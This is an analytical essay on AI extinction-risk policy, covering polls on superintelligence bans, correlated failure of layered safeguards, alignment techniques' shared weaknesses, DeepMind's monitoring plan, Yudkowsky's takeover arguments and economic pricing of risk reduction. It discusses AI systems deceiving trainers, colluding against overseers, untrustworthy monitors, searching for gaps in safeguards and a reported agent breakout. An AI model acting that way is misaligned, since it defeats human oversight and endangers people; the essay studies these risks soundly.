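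This makes it unlikely that a large certainty premium drives public support for bans. If most people valued eliminating the risk far above everything else, and believed a ban would do it, they would still have chosen the ban when standards were also an option. A smaller premium could still exist, since people may value certainty but not enough to give up the benefits of better AI, as a ban would require.

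Another possibility is that some respondents thought the standards would remove the danger completely while letting them keep the benefits. The standards would require guardrails that prevent people from making bioweapons with AI and prevent AI from evading human control, and the question didn't mention that the guardrails might fail. In that case, a certainty premium would have helped the standards too, and the ban would have lost to an option that seemed to remove the risk just as completely.

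A similar doubt applies to the poll's most popular idea, a "guaranteed" off switch for the most powerful AI systems, which 86% agreed with. Respondents did not have to give anything up for it or compare it with anything else. Leaving out the word "guaranteed" for half of them would have shown whether the guarantee affected their answers.

Earlier polls had asked about partial and complete measures separately. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, lists many of these polls, including four pairs that allow a rough comparison.

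| Pollster | Slower or conditional development | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute (US) | 70% for preventing AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities | 49% for a treaty banning smarter-than-human AI |
| Sentience Institute (US) | 69% for a six-month pause on some AI development | 63% for a ban on smarter-than-human AI |
| YouGov (UK) | 74% for preventing the quick creation of superhuman AI | Over 60% for a treaty with a global ban |
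| YouGov (UK) | 87% for making developers prove safety before release | 60% for outlawing smarter-than-human AI |

Prohibition drew less support every time. PauseAI had little reason to pick results that make prohibition look unpopular, so its list probably doesn't exaggerate the gap. But "quickly" is vague enough to attract people with very different policies in mind, and a treaty raises doubts about other countries that a domestic measure doesn't. In these polls, any support a ban gains from sounding complete is smaller than the support it loses for other reasons.

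### What advocates promise

Voters may learn about bans from campaigners, so it matters whether campaigners present a ban as the end of the danger. Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI, the group behind the British bill, has come close to doing so. The subheading of *The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025) calls the ozone hole "an existential threat to humanity stopped" by quick international action. A reader could easily conclude that a ban would also stop the threat from superintelligence.

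But the ozone treaty reduced the danger gradually, as countries phased out the harmful chemicals over many years. The ozone layer is still recovering, and in 2018 scientists discovered that somebody was secretly producing one of the banned chemicals again. The treaty is one of the most successful in history, but it is a better example of a large reduction in danger than of a sudden fall to zero.

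Miotti's later appeals are about urgency and shared interest. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act instead of "waiting for another warning shot". The central claim of *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) is that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. ControlAI's summary, in its introduction to that essay, is that countries need to ban superintelligence to stay in control.

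Supporters who say humanity cannot stay in control without a ban are not necessarily claiming that a ban would be enough. The guest commentary from RUSI proposes a national ban only as Britain's first step, to be followed by a coalition of states, on the grounds that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten Britain. ControlAI's draft law also requires plans for a superintelligence that somebody builds despite the ban, which would be pointless if the ban were certain to work.

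MIRI's argument has the same form. Its paper on the draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), argues that avoiding extinction would require "global coordination encompassing all relevant companies and governments". This argument doesn't depend on catastrophe being certain, either. The estimates the paper cites include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 20% chance of catastrophe and a survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

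MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky took a harder line in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023). He said a six-month moratorium would not fix the problem and called for one that was "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or militaries. This position follows from a very high estimate of the risk, as the arithmetic below shows, though it may also look like a refusal to value anything less than elimination.

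Some advocates of slowing AI development reject the idea that the risk can be removed. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it long enough for the world to prepare.

An older opinion essay, Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, comes closest to arguing from certainty. It calls for a global pause on the most advanced models, partly because research on aligning AI with human values can offer only probabilistic solutions. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who debated the essay's author, agrees about this limit but thinks such solutions may be better than nothing. A pause is also uncertain, because it may collapse or end badly, so anyone who rejects safety research for being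 uncertain should hold a pause to the same standard. However, the essay asks for a pause only during a public debate and does not promise that it would remove the danger.

### Other reasons to want a ban

People can support a complete ban without giving extra weight to certainty, for example if they think each AI project is very dangerous. Suppose ten companies are each building a superintelligence, and each independently has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. Stopping one company lowers the total risk only from 99.9% to 99.8%. Stopping nine still leaves a 50% risk, so stopping the last company removes 50 percentage points. A person with these estimates has good reason to insist on "no exceptions", even if they value every percentage point of risk reduction equally. If each company had only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, stopping any of them would remove about one point, whether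 it was the first or the last.

Estimates this high are common among people who seek out the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard event, where the median attendee put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 40–60% before the talks. The median AI researcher had answered 5% to a similar question in 2023. The attendees chose to come, so they don't represent the public, but campaigners are self-selected in much the same way.

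High estimates are less likely to explain the wider public's support, because Coleman and colleagues found a median estimate of only 5% for extinction from any cause. Researchers could test this explanation with surveys like Rethink Priorities' April 2023 survey, which asked 2,444 American adults about both a pause and the risk of extinction. If high estimates explain support, people with higher estimates should favour bans more strongly, and lowering the residual risk from 1% to zero should make little difference to them.

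Some people set a low limit on the risk they will accept. Common Dreams reports that William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress, told voters that "even a 5% chance" of an AI-enabled disaster was too high. Like the Australians who refused a 1% risk, Lawrence might accept a smaller one.

Distrust of AI companies is another likely reason. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. ScheerPost's *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports a November 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters for the campaign group Demand Progress, in which only 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety". Republicans, who trusted companies most, also supported the Sanders and Casar bill least. That fits this explanation,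 but their lower support could also be because the bill's sponsors are on the left.

People who distrust companies will expect company-run safeguards to fail, and may prefer a ban for that reason. The AI Policy Institute found that 62% preferred government-led safety standards and 24% preferred company-led ones. If distrust is the main reason people support a ban, support should fall when a trusted inspector runs the safeguards, even if the ban would leave no risk. A certainty premium would not depend on who runs the safeguards.

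People may also judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. A parent shows it by refusing a vaccine with rare, fatal side effects even though the disease kills more children. Someone with this bias would blame AI developers more for a disaster than for a cure that arrived ten years late. The 77% in the Axios poll who accepted delayed breakthroughs may have felt this way, but they could equally have thought that mistakes would do more harm than delay. The preference for standards over a ban suggests that omission bias is not dominant, since standards let companies keep building. A better test would offer an active measure that eliminates a danger, such as deploying a defensive AI. This should appeal to people who value certainty but not to those who dislike acting.

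The hardest explanation to separate from a certainty premium is the belief that nobody may impose a deadly risk on others without their consent. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". The Statement on Superintelligence demands both scientific consensus and public support, which makes sense if people have a right to decide as well as an interest in surviving.

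People who hold the strictest form of this belief, that no risk should be imposed without consent, would reject a 1% risk as firmly as a 10% risk and accept only zero. Their support for a ban would then jump when it promised zero risk, just as it would with a certainty premium. Asking whether they would accept a 1% risk after a fair public vote can distinguish the two explanations. If they would, they were objecting to having the risk imposed on them rather than to the remaining 1%.

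### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could give people a scenario with two AI dangers, at most one of which can happen. In it, an uncontrolled superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and misuse of weaker AI has a 30% chance of causing one. A ban would address the first danger and a package of safeguards the second, at the same cost. Four randomly chosen groups would see different residual risks, but within each group the two measures would lower the total risk by the same amount.

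| Risk the ban leaves, from 20% | Risk the safeguards leave, from 30% | Total risk with either measure | Ban's lead on the weighting curve | Ban's lead in proportional reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 30% | 0.10 | 33 points |
| 1% | 11% | 31% | 0.07 | 32 points |
| 5% | 15% | 35% | 0.03 | 25 points |
| 10% | 20% | 40% | 0.02 | 17 points |

If people care only about total risk, the ban should be equally popular in every group. Distrust of companies might make it more popular, but by about the same amount in each group. The last two columns show the ban's predicted lead among people who judge each danger separately. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve, the first percentage point of residual risk reduces that lead by nearly as much as the next four together, while for people who think in proportions, every point reduces it equally. The experiment could therefore distinguish a specific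 preference for zero risk from a general preference for large proportional cuts, which the waste-site study could not do.

In a second version, the safeguards would remove two percentage points more risk than the ban, so anyone who chose the ban would be accepting a higher total risk. If support for the ban rose only when it reduced its target risk to zero, that would be strong evidence of zero-risk bias. A third version would swap the roles, so that the safeguards eliminated their target risk and the ban left some. If people prefer certainty in general, more of them should then choose the safeguards. To account for consent, half of each group would read that citizens had voted to accept whatever risk remained.

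Two further groups would test whether people ignore a stated chance of failure. One group would read that the ban has a 70% chance of holding, that the 20% risk would be eliminated if it holds, and that the risk would stay at 20% if it doesn't. The other would read only that the ban leaves a 6% risk. Both descriptions imply the same risk, because 30% of 20% is 6%. Greater support for the ban in the first group would be evidence of pseudocertainty.

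The study would need about 400 people in each group to detect a difference between 50% and 60% support, and about 1,600 in each to detect a difference between 50% and 55%. Researchers should also ask participants afterwards how much risk they think the ban would leave. If someone read that the ban would leave a 0% risk but believed it would leave 5%, their answer can't show whether they would have given extra weight to eliminating the risk.

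## Can many partial safeguards add up to safety?

Researchers running such an experiment can state how much risk the safeguards leave. In real life somebody has to estimate it, and the easiest way is to multiply the safeguards' failure rates. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous failures, and they fail independently, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of them. This arithmetic explains much of the appeal of defense in depth, which means relying on several imperfect safeguards at once. Safety engineers often picture the safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if holes in every slice line up.

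Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. But if they all fail in exactly the same situations, the chance is 10%, and nine of the ten add no protection.

### How a common cause changes the arithmetic

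Most real safeguards fall somewhere between those extremes. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a common cause, such as a bug in software all three safeguards rely on, defeats them all at once, and that the rest of the time they fail independently. The share of failures that gets through is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, roughly fifty times the 0.1% that simple multiplication gives.

A fourth safeguard of the same quality would lower the 5.1% only to 5.0%, because the common cause would defeat it too. Halving the chance of the common cause would lower the 5.1% to 2.6%.

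Testing each safeguard separately won't reveal the problem. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) notes that reliability engineers use the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. Suppose each safeguard still misses 10% of failures, but a tenth of those misses have a common cause. About 1.1% of failures then get past all three, more than ten times what multiplication predicts, even though each safeguard's test result is unchanged.

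Safeguards can also fail together without sharing a fault, because some cases are harder than others. If one case in ten is hard, and each safeguard misses 91% of the hard cases and 1% of the easy ones, each misses 10% of all cases. Three such safeguards together miss 75% of the hard cases, or about 7.5% of all cases.

The correct way to assess several safeguards together is to ask how likely each is to fail once the earlier ones have failed. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, applies this method to human survival, with four layers of protection. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity might ban it, its goals might leave us unharmed, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If each layer has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. If each has only a 10%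 chance, it is about 66%. A ban is one of these layers, and a mathematical guarantee could be another, so a strategy can still be useful as a partial safeguard even if it falls short of the complete protection its supporters hoped for.

Partial measures, like complete ones, can thus be oversold. "Three safeguards stop 99.9% of failures" is true only if they fail independently, much as a proof protects people only if its premises hold. The exaggeration looks more serious when measured by the risk left than by the risk removed. With a baseline risk of 20%, multiplying the safeguards' failure rates gives a remaining risk of 0.02%, but the 5% common cause raises it to about 1%. That is fifty times as much, yet the safeguards still remove 19 of the 20 percentage points. Buyers could fairly complain about the exaggeration, but it would not justify discarding the safeguards.

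### Which AI alignment techniques share weaknesses?

Dung and Mai tried to find out how far techniques for training safe AI would fail in the same conditions. They took seven techniques and judged, from reasoning and earlier research, which of seven conditions might cause each to fail:

- Cost: developers won't pay for the technique, or won't accept a less capable AI.
- Leap: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
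- Deception: early in training, the AI starts pretending to share human goals.
- Collusion: several AI systems cooperate against the people overseeing them.
- Spillover: training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes the AI misbehave in many other ways.
- Hard checking: judging a piece of work is about as difficult as doing it.
- Poor transfer: good behaviour learned in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

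| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the AI's answers, and training favours the answers they like | Leap, deception, spillover, hard checking, poor transfer |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers using written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable AI | The same five, and collusion |
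| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | Leap, collusion, spillover, hard checking, poor transfer (cost unclear) |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter patterns inside the AI linked to traits such as honesty | Deception, poor transfer |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results | Cost, poor transfer |
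| Scientist AI | The AI explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own | Cost (leap and collusion unclear) |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train AI, but they share almost all their weaknesses. For example, if an AI learns early to pretend, using all three may protect people only slightly better than using one. Every technique except Scientist AI could also fail if what the AI learns in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

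Dung and Mai suggest combining debate with representation engineering, since each seems to work in most of the conditions where the other may fail. But their own table lists both as vulnerable to poor transfer. Cost, unlike the other conditions, adds up when developers combine techniques, so a cheap technique can't make up for an expensive one. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses, but private companies may be unwilling to pay for them, so Dung and Mai propose public funding. The two techniques look somewhat worse in the paper's text than in its table. In the text, Dung and Mai say that the AIs in iterated amplification might deceive people or collude, and that a powerful enough Scientist AI might cause a catastrophe by manipulating people, even if it had no goals at the start.

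They also recommend paying more for safeguards that differ from the existing ones, even if those safeguards are less reliable. Suppose the current safeguard misses 10% of failures. Adding one that misses only 5%, all of which the current one also misses, would leave 5% of failures uncaught. Adding one that misses 30%, but independently of the current one, would leave 3%.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Its main limitation is that it doesn't estimate how likely each condition is. Two techniques that share one likely weakness could be a worse pair than two that share three unlikely ones. The analysis also covers only ways of training AI. Dung and Mai consider monitoring and testing promising because they may have different weaknesses.

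### Measurements of shared failure

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says of defense in depth that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Researchers have begun to measure that value for safeguards against misuse. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* describes an earlier test of seven safeguards on one AI model. In all fifteen pairs the researchers could measure, the two safeguards tended to fail together. More misuse attempts got past the whole stack than multiplying the safeguards' individual failure rates would predict.

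Most of the association disappeared once the researchers allowed for how hard each case was. Safeguards therefore seem to fail together more because they face the same hard cases than because they are similar. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) provides similar evidence from two safeguards that read the same network and learned from the same examples, which should have made them especially likely to fail together. Their failures were the most strongly correlated of any pair, but the correlation was only slightly above the researchers' benchmark. If this holds more generally, a new safeguard needs both to be of a different kind and to do well on the cases the others tend to get wrong.

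The evidence from software is more worrying. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that AI may soon write, defend and test programs, so that one AI will overlook the flaws that another introduces. The paper cites an experiment in which AI coding agents using 23 different models wrote 48 programs to the same specification. The programs had substantial failures in common, as did programs that students wrote separately in a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson. The paper also cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Many safety plans use AI to check AI, so these checks could become less independent as the stakes rise.

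These studies concern misuse and software bugs. None measures how safeguards would fail against an AI that was itself trying to get past them.

### Plans built from imperfect measures

Some supporters of partial measures call their approach a playbook instead of a plan. A plan fails if any essential step fails, while each play can help even if people neglect the others. One version has four plays: alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, a careful company among the leading developers, and better security against theft. A voluntary standard full of loopholes might still push companies to spend more on safety, and governments could later turn it into law. Security that delays thieves by a few months would give careful developers that much more time.

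If the baseline risk is 20% and each play removes a quarter of whatever risk remains, the four plays lower it to 15%, then 11%, 8% and 6%, without any single play having to eliminate the risk. But if the baseline is 90% and each play removes only a hundredth of what remains, all four together leave 86%. The playbook therefore appeals to people who think humanity already has a reasonable chance and that ordinary effort can improve it. Some plays are also risky, since supporting a careful company could speed up the race it has joined.

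Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two lines of defense against an AI that works against its developers' intentions. The first is to train the AI to have the intended goals, partly by using AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. The researchers expect that "there will remain some holes" in this, so the second line limits the damage from an AI whose training has failed. Developers would treat it like an employee they don't trust, restricting its access and monitoring what it does. A monitor that uses little compute would read everything and pass suspicious cases to a more capable one.

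Shah and colleagues take seriously the risk that several safeguards could fail for the same reason. They want one group to build the safeguards and another to attack them in tests, so that the two are less likely to share blind spots. They also warn that an AI monitor might be untrustworthy and fail to report what it detects. They describe their approach as a research agenda with many unsolved problems, and leave new risks from superintelligence for later work.

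### The argument that any gap is fatal

Those later risks most concern Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides AI development into two periods. In the first, called Before, AI is too weak to kill everyone, so people survive their mistakes. In the second, called After, one or more AI systems could kill everyone if they preferred to. Researchers need methods that work After, but they can test them only Before.

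An AI that behaves well while it has no chance of taking over may behave differently once it has one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing a weaker AI to testing whether a colleague would make a good dictator by putting him in charge of a town whose residents can still beat him up. Researchers could try to convince the weaker AI that it had a real chance to take over, but they would then be studying only AIs they can fool.

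In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) discusses the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France built along its borders before the Second World War. The French left a gap at the Ardennes because they expected the forest to slow an invader until their troops could arrive, but in 1940 the German army got through too quickly. France had taken many separate measures, but in Yudkowsky's view they "collectively formed a single shot", because France could not start the war again with better forts. He would say the same of a plan in which several superintelligences keep one another in check, since people would get only one chance to make it work.

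The example also shows why multiplying miss rates can mislead when the danger is intelligent. Forts along 95% of a border would stop 95% of invasions if invaders crossed at random points, but they may stop none if invaders look for the gap. A sufficiently capable AI would likewise search for whatever its developers had missed.

Even if any gap is fatal, partial work can be valuable because it makes a gap less likely. Suppose there are many possible routes past an AI's safeguards, each route is independently open with the same probability, and the AI will find any that is open.

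| Number of routes | Chance that each is open | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1%, cut to 0.5% | 63%, cut to 39% |
| 1,000 | 1%, cut to 0.5% | 99.996%, cut to 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1%, cut to 0.01% | 63%, cut to 10% |

With 100 routes, halving the chance that each is open lowers the total risk by 24 percentage points. With 1,000 routes, the same improvement lowers it by less than one point, and most of the benefit comes only when the safeguards are nearly perfect. Someone who expects many routes can therefore reasonably think that modest improvements achieve little, without overvaluing certainty.

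In *AGI ruin a list of lethalities*, Yudkowsky writes that he is asking only for "a significant chance of there being any survivors", rather than certainty, and that even this is too difficult. He predicts that partial measures will remove very little risk, but he does not dismiss the value of whatever risk they do remove. By contrast, in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) set the goal at zero successful attacks on a superintelligent system's safety mechanisms, because a single failure could be beyond recovery. They added that no security system can achieve this. Anyone who accepts both claims has to oppose building superintelligence or accept some risk.

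### The doomed rock climber

A safeguard might even increase the danger by postponing failure. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Without the chalk she will fall soon and break a few bones, but with it she will climb higher before she falls, and may die.

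Their argument about AI has four premises. A safety failure, meaning an event that kills at least 10,000 people, will happen at some point. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be. Safeguards delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. And people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse. It follows that people shouldn't provide the safeguards.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three ways to resist this conclusion. Optimists believe that safety can improve faster than the danger grows, so a failure may never happen. Those who favour mitigation would limit the harm a failure causes. Holists also consider what happens before and after the first failure. For example, AI may do a great deal of good before it, and people may learn from it.

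Cappelen and colleagues reply by pointing to three features of AI. The first, bottlenecking, is that every safeguard depends somewhere on fallible people or machines, such as a programmer or an off switch, which limits its reliability. The second, the perfection barrier, is the difficulty of getting from very good safety to near-perfect safety. In darts, hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye may be more than ten times as hard as hitting the whole bullseye, whereas causing damage takes no such precision. The third, equilibrium fluctuation, is that even if AI helps safety keep pace with danger on average, danger will sometimes pull ahead, and with very powerful AI one brief lapse could be catastrophic.

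These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but the case against safeguards also depends on what happens after an early failure. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a late one would kill all 8.1 billion. If the early failure would end dangerous AI development for good, a safeguard that delayed failure would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of the late failure to about one in a million. But developers might carry on after an early disaster. If it had only a 10% chance of stopping them, and the late failure were otherwise certain, refusing the safeguard would leave a 90% risk of extinction, while using one with a 20% chance of preventing failure altogether would leave an 80% risk.

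Cappelen and colleagues concede part of this. If a terrorist is going to attack a village, then a town and then a city, saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but it is plainly right if the later attacks will happen anyway. They reply that with AI, an early disaster might prevent a later one. In an example from *AI Survival Stories*, a safeguard stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. The paper does not conclude that people should let every accident happen, since a given accident may make a ban only slightly more likely. It recommends using the accidents and near misses that do occur to win support for a ban.

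In a discussion of *AI safety a climb to Armageddon*, an online post about the argument, one reader objected that many advocates mainly want a pause. A pause is more like persuading the climber to stop than like providing chalk. The argument therefore applies best to safeguards that let developers go further than they otherwise would. Human feedback, for example, makes AI more useful as well as better behaved, and Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Such a safeguard could raise the total risk even if it prevented most of the failures it was meant to address.

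### Does failure come in degrees or all at once?

Google DeepMind's approach assumes what Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity, meaning that AI's general abilities will not make large sudden jumps if inputs such as computing power grow fairly gradually. Progress could still be very fast, but each new system would be only somewhat more capable than the last, so flaws would appear while people could still survive and fix them. On this assumption, failures vary in severity, and each partial safeguard can make the next failure less likely or less harmful.

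Yudkowsky replies that gradual progress does not guarantee a second chance, because there will still be a first time that an AI could really win. When Germany invaded France, its battalions crossed the border one after another, yet France had no time to rebuild its defences between them.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post points out that people can agree about that and still disagree about the risk, because they differ over how much the lessons from weaker systems will carry over. Suppose five survivable failures come before the first AI able to kill everyone, and that this AI would have a 90% chance of doing so if people had learned nothing beforehand. The final risk is 15% if the lessons from each failure remove 30% of the remaining risk, but 81% if they remove only 2%.

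The lessons also depend on AI systems trying and failing to take over before they are strong enough to succeed. *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* suggests that an AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway, because it expects more powerful AIs to come later. That would give people a warning, but a later AI with a 95% chance would still be in a significantly new situation. A Lawfare review of the book lists what happens before the first superhuman system as one of three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled.

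People survived the breakout by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 and could study it. That fits the view that failures come in degrees, but Yudkowsky and Soares can say that it happened before any AI was capable of killing everyone. Researchers could learn more by recording how often a fix for one generation of AI still works, unchanged, on much more capable ones. A consistently high rate would be evidence for building up partial safeguards, and a falling rate would be evidence against relying on them. In either case, the record could not include the first AI capable of killing everyone.

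## How do economists, funders and researchers price a percentage point of risk?

Safeguards that remove only part of a risk cost money, so somebody has to decide what a small reduction is worth. American government agencies do this for ordinary hazards using what economists call the value of a statistical life. If a road improvement lowers the risk of death by one in a million for each of a million people, it saves one life on average, and the agencies would value it at about $10 million, or $10 a person.

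In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies the same rate to AI. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US economic output (GDP) per person, about $85,000. If the danger arrives within 20 years, people could justify paying 5% to 6% of GDP every year to remove it, even if they cared nothing for future generations. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was roughly 0.3%.

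### What the money would buy

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole 1% risk, but spending might remove only some of it. In the main case of the model, Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk. A year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, and a second year's GDP would remove half of what remains of it. The first year's GDP would therefore cut a 1% risk by 0.25 percentage points and the second by 0.125, and no amount of spending could cut it by more than 0.5.

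Jones then solves the model for the level of spending at which one more dollar would buy just a dollar's worth of safety. If the danger arrives in ten years, that level is 15.8% of GDP a year until then, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including baseline risks from zero to 2%. In about 65% of them, it was best to spend at least 1% of GDP a year, because a person's remaining life is worth around 180 times what they consume in a year. In another 33%, it was best to spend nothing, mostly because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

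However, the main result doesn't add up. Ten years of spending at 15.8% of GDP is about $134,000 a person. At $10 million a life, cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000, and even eliminating it would be worth only $100,000. The equations in the March 2025 version seem to measure spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in multiples of one year's consumption. This overstates the return on safety spending about tenfold.

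With both quantities in the same units, the model would support no spending on a 1% risk. Spending would become worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%, and the best level would be 8.3% of GDP a year for a 5% risk and 15.8% for a 10% risk. Most of the simulations would also support no spending, since none assumes a risk above 2%. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Spending well over 1% of GDP is still justified for anyone who accepts those estimates and the model's other assumptions.

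In this model, every percentage point of risk removed brings the same benefit, including the last, but the cost of removing each point rises as the easy reductions run out. Only half of the risk can be removed, and a society that followed the model would stop before removing all of that half. It would not regard the remaining risk as a failure.

The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner doubted that a constant rate makes sense for very small risks. He argued that what people will pay to avoid a risk falls faster than its probability, and that they might ask for no compensation at all to bear a minuscule one. He therefore valued each life at only $50,000 when assessing the chance that a particle accelerator destroys the planet. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis of that danger, rejects the discount because the value of a life does not depend on how likely the person is to lose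 it. Using a standard $5 million per life makes the same risk a hundred times as costly. If Posner is right about how people behave, they will pay less to remove the last small part of a risk than its size justifies, which is the opposite of a certainty premium.

### Paying to reach zero

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate what share of consumption a planner acting for all of humanity would give up, every year forever, to eliminate a 10% chance that advanced AI will cause immediate extinction. They assume that if humanity survives, AI will make the economy grow very fast. The planner would give up around 70% or more in every version of this scenario, and 87.5% in the central one, where the economy grows by 30% a year.

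An economy growing that fast multiplies consumption by eight in about seven years, so people who gave up seven eighths of their consumption would live as they did seven years earlier. That is a modest sacrifice for people who expect extraordinary wealth and would avoid a one-in-ten chance of death.

These figures are prices for eliminating AI risk, because Growiec and Prettner compare a world with that risk only to one without it. But their assumptions also imply a price for reducing the risk only partly.

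| Change in the risk of extinction | Share of yearly consumption the planner would give up |
|---|---|
| 10% to 9% | 20% |
| 10% to 5% | 66% |
| 10% to 1% | 85% |
| 10% to 0% | 87.5% |
| 1% to 0% | 19% |

*Central case, with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate. Only the 87.5% is Growiec and Prettner's own figure.*

A planner who would pay 87.5% of their wealth to eliminate the risk would pay 85% to reduce it to 1%, so almost none of the price depends on reaching zero. Removing the first percentage point is worth slightly more than removing the last one on its own. This is the dead-anyway effect again, because the planner gives up the wealth only in worlds where humanity survives.

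With a more realistic aversion to risk, the same planner would build the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction was below 0.28%. That limit is strict, but someone who demanded absolute safety would refuse any risk above zero.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. The planner's willingness to pay is not enough to establish this, because it measures only what a reduction in risk is worth, not whether anyone can achieve it. If another billion dollars of research would barely lower the risk, people could value safety very highly and still be right not to spend the money.

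Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that people who come to see extinction as more likely also become more impatient, and so have less reason to make sacrifices now to prevent it. The exception is a measure, such as a pause, that people believe will lower the risk, because that belief makes the future seem worth investing in again.

### What funders would pay for a basis point

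Charitable funders have far less money than governments, so they usually think in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. In 2021 a researcher asked on an online forum how much donors in effective altruism should pay to reduce existential risk by one basis point. One respondent multiplied 700,000 expected deaths by $5,000, roughly what the best global health charities need to save a life, and got $3.5 billion. Another valued all future years of human life and got $333 billion with a 3% annual discount rate, but $100 trillion with a 0.01% rate. Others gave gut estimates of $100 million to $1 billion.

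Much of the gap arose because some people estimated what a basis point of risk reduction is worth, while others estimated what a buyer should pay for one. Someone dying of thirst might value a bottle of water at everything they own, but they shouldn't pay more than a dollar if the shop next door sells it for a dollar. Likewise, a donor with a fixed budget does the most good by buying the cheapest reductions available, however much each is worth.

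The researcher then proposed a fund built around the second question. *.01% Fund* (2022) suggests looking for projects that could each cut existential risk by at least one basis point, at a cost of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point. One basis point equals 100 microdooms, each a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, so this is $1 million to $10 million per microdoom. Six months later the author added that the figures were off-the-cuff, that the true price was probably higher, and that there were no plans to launch the fund.

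The proposal judges projects by what they would achieve "assuming everything goes well". Suppose a $100 million project would cut the risk by one basis point, or 100 microdooms, if it succeeded, but has only a 10% chance of success. Its advertised price is $1 million per microdoom, but on average it averts only 10 microdooms, at $10 million each. A donor who forgot the condition would overpay tenfold, the same kind of error as treating a conditional guarantee as unconditional.

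In July 2026, a researcher posted two further thresholds that he had worked out some years earlier by dividing the cost of eliminating the risk equally among the basis points removed. The lower threshold, about $5.4 million per basis point, assumes that donors concerned with existential risk spend all their money and bring the risk to zero. He would enthusiastically fund anything cheaper. The upper threshold, about $3 billion per basis point, assumes a project that employs tens of millions of people for decades and lowers the risk from 100% to zero. He would reject anything more expensive, because even all of humanity could not afford to solve the problem at that price.

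| Basis for the price | Per basis point | Per microdoom |
|---|---|---|
| Donors' whole budget, if it removed all the risk | $5.4 million | $54,000 |
| Median estimate for technical AI safety research | $27 million | $270,000 |
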